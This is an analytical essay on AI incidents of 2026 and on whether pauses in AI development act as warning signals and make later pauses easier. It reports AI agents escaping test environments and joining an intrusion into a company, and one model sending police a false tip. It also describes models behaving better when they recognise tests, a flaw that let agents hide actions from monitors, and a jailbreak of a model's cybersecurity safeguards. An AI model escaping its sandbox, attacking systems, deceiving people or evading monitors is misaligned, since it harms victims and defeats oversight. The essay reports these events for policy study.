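| 16 July | Hugging Face reported an intrusion that had taken place from 11 to 13 July |
| Later in July | OpenAI said its models had escaped a test environment and were responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic said its models had breached three organisations during tests, in incidents dating back to April |
| 26 August | METR reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack |
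| Early September | Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident |
| Late September | OpenAI said its agents had probed US government websites |
| October | Anthropic's models had tried to access government sites, and one had sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide |

Meta also reported similar incidents involving its own models, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

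The delays are worrying for anyone who plans to stop at the last moment. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim had made it public. Anthropic found its breaches only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look, and some had gone unnoticed for about three months. Shulman was thinking of a critical period that might last two months, and with delays like these, a company could spend much of that period unaware that anything had happened.

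The incidents can also be interpreted in several ways. METR concluded that OpenAI's agents mainly seemed to want to understand how the test would score them. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner that had left the models connected to the internet, and it did not think the models had deliberately tried to escape. A sceptic can therefore regard all this as careless testing. Others can answer that hundreds of agents cooperated in breaking into a company without anyone asking them to, and that the harm to the company was no smaller because the agents weren't trying to take over the world. A co-founder of Google DeepMind called the hacks "early warning shots", according to a headline in The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

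These events are strong evidence that some warning would come, but we can't infer from them whether more capable systems would be as easy to catch.

### What the US government did

President Trump rejected an AI slowdown in mid-September, days after executives of the leading companies asked for one. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, and he called people who wanted to slow it a negative force (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Chitwood 2026, TheWrap). Later that month he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

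On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it morally binding. It could make later incidents easier to detect, but it doesn't require anyone to stop after one.

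The most forceful American response came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on 30 September that the commission was investigating the two companies. Two weeks later the commission sent them legal demands for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand was more than 50 pages long, and the commission also planned to question senior executives under oath.

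The inquiry is weaker evidence of a response to the July attack than it first appears, because Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The commission can sue companies that deceive or unfairly harm consumers. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests go on to hack someone. Such liability would give companies a reason to test more carefully, but the commission would not be deciding whether they should build the next model.

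Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, along with a regular dialogue, which the American side called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Such a channel could help with the problem Yudkowsky described, because each government would know that the other had heard about an incident, though they would still have to agree on what it meant.

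Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced bills that would restrict any AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process was working, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Both bills were still in committee in late November, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Companies have already built models above the threshold, so the pause would start when the law took effect and would depend little on anyone recognising a danger signal.

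Voters were more successful at stopping data centres. Roughly 45 local measures were on the ballot in the November elections, and about 33 restrictive ones passed, but Landes attributes those votes mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

### What Britain did

The British Parliament went further than Congress in discussing a ban. On 8 September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit artificial superintelligence. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government said the bill was not the right approach, and it also rejected a proposal for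 an emergency "kill switch". Bills like Sobel's rarely become law without government support.

The bill defines superintelligence by its effects, as an AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can overcome or evade the authorities. Officials would struggle to show that a system met this definition before it did any damage. The bill partly addresses this problem by letting the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could be used to build such a system.

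By November the subject was on the government's own agenda. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, was preparing to lead the first House of Commons debate on regulating advanced AI (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He found it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown since he took office in July (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

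Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies, to agree on four principles at its summit in Manchester in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists them as human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and public benefit. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, and said the world could not wait until the summit to act. If the critical period lasts only months and starts soon, an agreement planned for late 2027 could easily come too late.

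Andy Burnham mentioned a recent cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which he believed had involved AI. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* notes that nobody had yet established who was responsible. Attackers who use AI as a tool pose a different danger from AI agents that act against their developers' wishes, and a pause in training would do little about tools that attackers already have. As incidents accumulate, the public may find it harder to tell which ones are reasons for a halt.

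### Whether this was a signal

The events of 2026 were a warning shot, but they did not prompt a common response. Politicians and the public heard about them, and people who already worried about AI became more willing to say so. But leaders drew incompatible conclusions: Trump wanted to keep going, Amodei wanted slower progress, Burnham wanted international principles and Sanders wanted to stop. Two months after hundreds of agents hacked a company, Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, still thought that significant safety legislation was unlikely before major incidents occurred, and so apparently did not consider the attack a major incident.

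The response was mostly preparation, and in some cases little more than discussion. Investigations, auditors, an incident channel and planned safety standards could help governments order a halt later. None of the governments stopped the development of more powerful models, although OpenAI paused some of its training. Soares predicted that warning shots would barely change policy. That looks too pessimistic for Britain but closer to the truth for the United States, where the most important companies are based.

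It is also hard to say how much the attack itself influenced lawmakers. Seven weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure and Sobel's bill. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in the same week as the bill, warning that AI could kill everyone. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, gives Coxon much of the credit for alerting lawmakers. Coxon's warning may have been more persuasive than the attack, or it may have persuaded people because the attack had already alarmed them.

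Earlier campaigning seems to have helped too. In February, five months before the attack, the Labour peer Philip Hunt called for a moratorium on superintelligence in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. ControlAI already had a bill and a network of sympathetic politicians when interest rose. This fits Elmore's claim that an incident helps people who have prepared for it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants governments to act without waiting for another incident.

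Governments may face more pressure to act next time. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that governments accept higher economic costs once they see a technology as a security threat. But security officials can also conclude that their country must build the most powerful systems before its rivals do, which is roughly Trump's view.

The break-even model used a single probability, r, for recognising the danger, but a coordinated pause needs several parties to recognise it. Suppose the American government, the Chinese government and the leading companies each have a 60% chance of doing so in time. If their judgements were independent, the chance that all three would recognise it in time would be 0.6³, or about 22%. In practice they would see some of the same evidence and influence one another, so the chance would be higher, up to 60%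 if they always agreed. The disagreements of 2026 suggest that it would be well below 60%.

### Why measurements may not supply the signal

Governments could in principle agree to stop when AI reaches a certain score, rather than wait for an incident and then argue about what the agents involved had intended. The best-known candidate for such a measurement is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

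METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to results on tasks of different lengths. One way to write such a curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and b is how sharply success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%.

A model's horizon becomes hard to estimate when it succeeds at more than half of even the longest tasks. Suppose it completes 70% of the tasks that take 16 hours. Its horizon is about 37 hours if b is 1, but 87 hours if b is 0.5. Without longer tasks, researchers have little evidence for which value is right. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In March 2026, it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more.

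If governments had agreed that month to halt when models reached a 40-hour horizon, about a working week, the signal would probably have come too late or not at all. Recent estimates suggest that the horizon doubles about every four months, so models could have reached 40 hours by late August, when METR had no reliable way to confirm it. Longer test tasks would help, but they are slow to make because a skilled person has to do each one to establish how long it takes, which can mean a month of work for a single task.

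Another weakness of behavioural tests is that a model may behave better than usual when it recognises one. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 10% of real situations but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises half its tests, researchers will see dangerous behaviour in 5% of them. If a later version recognises nine-tenths, they will see it in only 1%, even though the model is just as dangerous in real situations. This is already a practical concern, because Astra recognised about half of its tests.

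Research by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, suggests that more capable models could cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect. AISI defines cheating as breaking the rules of a task or going beyond what the task allows. A threshold based on the number of violations that testers catch could therefore become less reliable as the violations become more serious.

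The signal Shulman and Patel would most like to have is the start of self-accelerating AI research, but the experts best placed to see it disagree about whether it has begun. Amodei thinks it has, while sceptics such as Ramez Naam doubt it. AISI took a position between them. In a letter that Burnham cited on 30 November, it said that self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months" and that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control it, but it remained "highly uncertain" about this. Much of the evidence is inside the companies, a difficulty Yudkowsky described when he distinguished the best-informed people in a field from everyone else.

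AISI was more definite about safety methods, finding no reliable evidence that current ones would be good enough for substantially more capable systems. If developers had to prove their models were safe, as Anthropic has recommended for the whole industry, that lack of evidence alone could stop them. Anthropic recently acted on a narrower version of this idea when it delayed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and the company wanted a higher standard of safety before training began.

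## Whether one stop makes the next easier

OpenAI had already paused training twice since July when Anthropic delayed its next flagship model in November 2026. These stops give some direct evidence on a question that Shulman, Davidson and Grace had to guess at. The evidence covers only a few months, so older cases are useful too, especially those in which people stopped something and later had to decide whether to stop again.

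A first stop can teach officials and engineers how to carry out another. They write procedures, train staff and find out which work they can't safely interrupt. As Grace argues, doing something once also makes it harder to call it impossible. But the same country may be less willing to stop again if people remember the losses and saw no benefit, and the groups that lost most may persuade legislators to forbid another stop.

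### Covid restrictions

In the spring of 2020, governments closed schools and businesses and told people to stay at home, and many later had to decide several times whether to do it again. People complied less as the year went on. Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues (2021), in *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours*, used surveys from 14 countries and found that people gradually kept less distance from each other, while mask-wearing, which is easier, held up better. In *Lockdown Fatigue* (2021), Goldstein, Levy Yeyati and Sartorio studied 152 countries and estimated that strict lockdowns prevented fewer deaths after about four months, partly because they reduced people's movements less.

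These studies measured fatigue during one long emergency, so they are better evidence about a long AI pause than about a second pause. The House of Commons approved England's third national lockdown in January 2021 by 524 votes to 16. That December, about 100 Conservative MPs voted against their own government's plan to require Covid passes at nightclubs and large events, a far milder measure. The MPs had probably lost patience, but they were also responding to a smaller danger, because vaccines had made the disease much less deadly by then.

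American opinion turned against the pandemic restrictions less than the political arguments might suggest. Five years after the pandemic began, a Pew Research Center survey found that 38% of Americans thought there should have been fewer restrictions in their area, 18% thought there should have been more, and 44% thought the level had been about right.

State legislators went further than the average voter. By September 2021, Kaiser Health News had counted at least 26 states with new laws that permanently weakened public-health powers. Idaho let county commissioners veto health orders, for example, and Arkansas banned most mask mandates. Pennsylvania voters amended the state constitution so that a governor's emergency declaration expires after 21 days unless the legislature extends it.

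The restrictions clearly caused these laws, since legislators were reacting to particular orders and limited the powers used to issue them. This is the best evidence that one stop can make the next harder. Many of the laws still allow emergency orders but give elected politicians more control over them, so a frightened public could get new restrictions, perhaps after a delay. A delay of a few weeks would matter more for AI if the critical period lasted only two months.

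The pandemic also left the world better at making vaccines. Researchers had effective ones within a year of identifying the virus, and governments and companies gained factories, trial networks and experience of approving products quickly. These gains came from public money and earlier research rather than from lockdowns, which kept more people alive until the vaccines arrived. An AI pause would likewise leave little behind unless somebody paid for useful work during it. Governments can also abandon what they have built. In August 2025, the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although two of the most successful Covid vaccines were mRNA vaccines.

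A pause in AI training would disrupt daily life much less than a lockdown. Nobody would have to stay at home, and people could keep using the AI they already had, so mass resentment is less likely. But the companies that lost money would be few, rich and already organised, and they could press for laws like those the states passed after Covid.

### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

In gain-of-function research, virologists give viruses new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, to learn how dangerous strains might evolve. In January 2012, leading influenza researchers agreed to stop such experiments on bird flu for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

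The White House imposed a broader pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked those already doing such work to stop. The pause affected about 20 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, exempted roughly half of them. Some of the exempted projects were developing mice needed to test MERS treatments.

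Opponents organised before the pause began. In July 2014, one group of scientists called for limits on the research, and others quickly responded by forming a rival group, Scientists for Science, to defend it. The government still imposed the pause three months later.

Officials used the pause to commission a study of risks and benefits and to hold public meetings. In December 2017 they replaced the pause with a special review that could stop the riskiest projects. The review committee examined only a handful of projects in the years that followed.

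In May 2025, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries of concern. He also suspended funding for such research elsewhere until officials had written a stricter policy. The 2014 pause probably did little to cause either decision. Covid had killed millions of people since then, and Trump and many of his supporters believed the virus had escaped from a Chinese laboratory. The order's definition of dangerous research also closely follows a list of seven harmful effects in a 2012 policy, so officials would have had most of that definition without the pause.

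The researchers and their funders stopped some of this work three times in 13 years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that society will tolerate only one pause. But each stop followed a new alarm, as Shulman would expect, and nothing suggests that the earlier stops made officials more eager to impose later ones.

### The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. In a letter published in July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as adding genes for antibiotic resistance to bacteria that lacked them. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied, although no law required it.

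About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its risk, but they ruled out the most dangerous experiments. The NIH turned their recommendations into guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. Universities still have the local biosafety committees that grew out of those guidelines.

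A second stop came almost immediately, in July 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A panel of residents studied the subject for several months and recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977. The scientists' moratorium had helped make the research a public issue, so it probably contributed to the city's decision to halt the experiments. The guidelines also gave residents something to approve, which made the second stop easier to end.

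Biologists tried to repeat the approach decades later. In 2015, Berg was among the scientists who discouraged using gene editing to make inheritable changes in people, and in 2019 he joined a call for a formal moratorium. Between the two appeals, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. The precedent made it natural for scientists to ask for restraint again, but did not ensure that everyone would comply.

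The 1974 moratorium was also unusually easy to keep. Few laboratories could do the experiments, hardly anyone had yet built a business on them, and the people who asked for the stop would have to observe it themselves. AI companies, by contrast, now have investors who expect them to release new models.

### The government stops a release

The US government ordered one of the AI stops of 2026 and requested another. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the officials barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* reported that the order included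 Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

The suspension lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). During that time, Anthropic worked with the Commerce Department and the government's AI testing centre. It left the model unchanged and added a filter that detects requests using the reported jailbreak and sends them to an older model. Anthropic says the filter stops the jailbreak in more than 99% of tests.

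Anthropic argued that the episode was unnecessary because rival models could find the same software flaws. During the suspension, thezvi wrote in *AI #173* that the repair officials wanted was impossible, because a model skilled enough to write secure code can also attack it. The filter is consistent with this claim, since it blocks one way of asking for help but leaves the underlying skill in place. This stop therefore improved safety modestly at best.

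The order caused some backlash. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a small technology website, reports that researchers signed open letters demanding the model's return and that members of Congress from both parties asked for the order's legal basis. Some of the anger may have been about the government's motives. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March, so critics could see the order as part of a feud with the company.

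The Commerce Department also kept the right to bring the restrictions back. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on rules for future models and report malicious activity. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the result as a fragile truce. Another order might be quicker because both sides now know the procedure, but Anthropic has more reason to prepare a legal challenge.

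Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that later in June the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and that OpenAI released it only to a small group of approved customers. The limit covered only the release of a finished model, though some people called it a pause.

OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose its best product overnight, which may have made it more willing to agree. If so, the first stop made the next one easier. But Trump had also signed an order in June inviting companies to show the government powerful models up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, so OpenAI might have cooperated anyway. Three months later, he refused to slow AI development. His administration's willingness to hold back particular models did not lead to support for a general pause.

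### The companies stop themselves

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's first pause, which followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers then decided, one workload at a time, what could safely resume.

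OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI used the time to isolate its models better from the internet and from each other. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. It wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no total, but it estimated that monitoring now takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI will keep using this extra computing power long after the two weeks.

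The second pause began on 20 September, after a model in training got limited access to the internet. OpenAI announced it five days later, and KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described it as the second in three months. OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

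During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company used, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before it resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that one of the flaws was in Brotli. Many other organisations use this data-compression tool, so people outside the company benefited too.

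The discoveries also show how much the summer's work missed. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported further weaknesses found in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

OpenAI then held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned an October release but dropped the plan after the model did worse in safety tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). The company later called this a delay to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. On 17 November, seven weeks after the news broke, OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais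 para serem lançadas* (2026) reported.

Anthropic paused some of its work twice. On 31 August, it said it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside partners and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In November, it put off pretraining its next flagship model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were making the same move. The company had also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the delay.

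| Stop in 2026 | Who decided | How long | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | US government | 18 days in June | All public use |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | From late June | Release beyond approved customers |
| OpenAI's first pause | OpenAI | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Some reinforcement learning |
| Anthropic's training environments | Anthropic | Several weeks in summer | Riskier environments and outside cyber tests |
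| OpenAI's second pause | OpenAI | 11 days from 20 September | Training and internal use of its most advanced models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Never released; successor came out on 17 November | One public release |
| Anthropic's next flagship | Anthropic | At least six weeks, until January | Pretraining |

### Whether the second pause was easier

OpenAI's two pauses are the best evidence from AI for Grace's claim, because the company had better tools for the second. In July, OpenAI took a week to work out that its own agents had attacked another company. It extended its monitoring during the first pause, which very likely helped it react faster to the September incident. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that an AI monitor caught that incident, and that the company has since built a central system for stopping its models.

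OpenAI also seems to have become more willing to stop. *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, reports that the company expects to need more pauses as the technology develops and new problems appear. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that all developers agree not to go beyond a shared level of capability until they can monitor their models better. He suggested combining several measures of capability, including how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, because developers train on different data and improve their models in other ways afterwards.

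The first pause may not have caused this change of attitude. Pachocki was already calling for voluntary slowdowns on 6 September, two weeks before the second pause, and he was worried about how fast AI was improving. A company that faces more dangerous models and more frequent incidents will probably stop more often, even if each stop is as hard as the last.

The companies' own stops provoked little of the opposition that Bostrom feared. Politicians and technology experts were pressing developers to slow down further. Customers kept the products they had, except for those affected by the Fable 5 order, which was the stop that drew protests. Investors were not obviously frightened either. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November, less than three months after disclosing its first stop, though it did not announce the delay to its next flagship until 11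 days later.

Competition may still have kept the stops short. In November, Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time. He thinks only a law can make every developer follow such rules, so he does not expect voluntary stops to spread by example alone.

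OpenAI's September pause largely avoided the problem Davidson worried about, that an early pause would produce nothing visibly useful, because engineers had specific flaws to find and fix and could resume once they had done so. A halt imposed because nobody knows how to control a superhuman AI would not come with specific flaws to fix. OpenAI has shown that it can stop for 11 days and start again, which is useful practice for the first days of a halt but little evidence of whether it, or any government, would sustain one for a year.

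### A pause that never ends

All of this assumes that a first pause ends. In 2023 Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would legally restrict advanced AI with no fixed end date, and for more than ten years longer than it otherwise would have. A government could do this by banning the technology openly, repeatedly extending a temporary pause, or setting rules too strict for anyone to meet.

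Barnett's main reason was that nobody knows how to prove that an AI is safe. If a model might be hiding its intentions, officials can always ask for more evidence. A longer pause would also make restarting look more frightening, because the compute overhang would keep growing. The AI winter that wolajacy fears would have a similar result, but investors rather than officials would be holding AI back.

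Barnett acknowledged that governments and scientists had lifted some moratoriums quickly, including those on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research. His examples of temporary measures that lasted are more complicated. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon followed. The 1963 treaty banning above-ground tests came after this pause had collapsed. It still allowed underground testing, so states gave up less than they would under a permanent halt to AI.

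Germany ordered its oldest nuclear reactors to close for three months in 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, and they never reopened. But an earlier government had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and a later one had only just postponed the closures. The pause returned the country to a policy that many Germans already supported.

The two moratoriums that ended did so after scientists or officials had written new rules under which work could resume. Researchers badly wanted to resume, and AI developers would want to at least as much. But biologists could describe precautions that most of their colleagues accepted, while AISI has found no reliable evidence that current safety methods will be good enough for much more capable AI. An AI pause would probably end if it were tied to specific repairs, but it could continue for decades if developers first had to prove superhuman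 AI safe.

A permanent pause would also be hard to enforce. Barnett estimated that if an international ban raised the cost of producing chips by 1,000%, progress in hardware could cancel the increase within about a decade. He assumed that the price of computing would keep halving every two to three years. A 1,000% increase makes chips 11 times as expensive to produce, so cancelling it would take about 3.5 halvings, or roughly 7 to 10 years. Better algorithms would shorten that time. He concluded that maintaining a ban for more than a few decades might require a worldwide police state.

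His figures depend on research continuing at about its usual speed, which a strict ban would try to prevent. But if he is right, a pause could fail even if no government lifted it, and the world would then need another way to stop AI when it became dangerous. People who fear this still have a reason to care about later pauses, unlike those who think governments could keep the ban in force and so expect no later pause.

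The possibility that a pause lasts partly cancels the fear that it will use up the next one. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a halt at the critical moment if nobody pauses early, and an early pause that has already ended would lower this to 25%. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that the early pause would still be in force. The total chance that AI development is stopped when it matters is then

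0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.

This is the same 40% as without an early pause. If the pause has more than a 20% chance of lasting, pausing early makes a stop at the critical moment more likely. Barnett's range of 10% to 50% can't be used directly for that chance, because he was estimating how likely society was to restrict AI for a long time at all, not how likely a particular pause was to last. But anyone who considers a permanent pause likely can't also give much weight to the danger that pausing early will prevent a later halt. They have to object to the pause's own effects, such as delaying cures for diseases or giving governments too much power over research.
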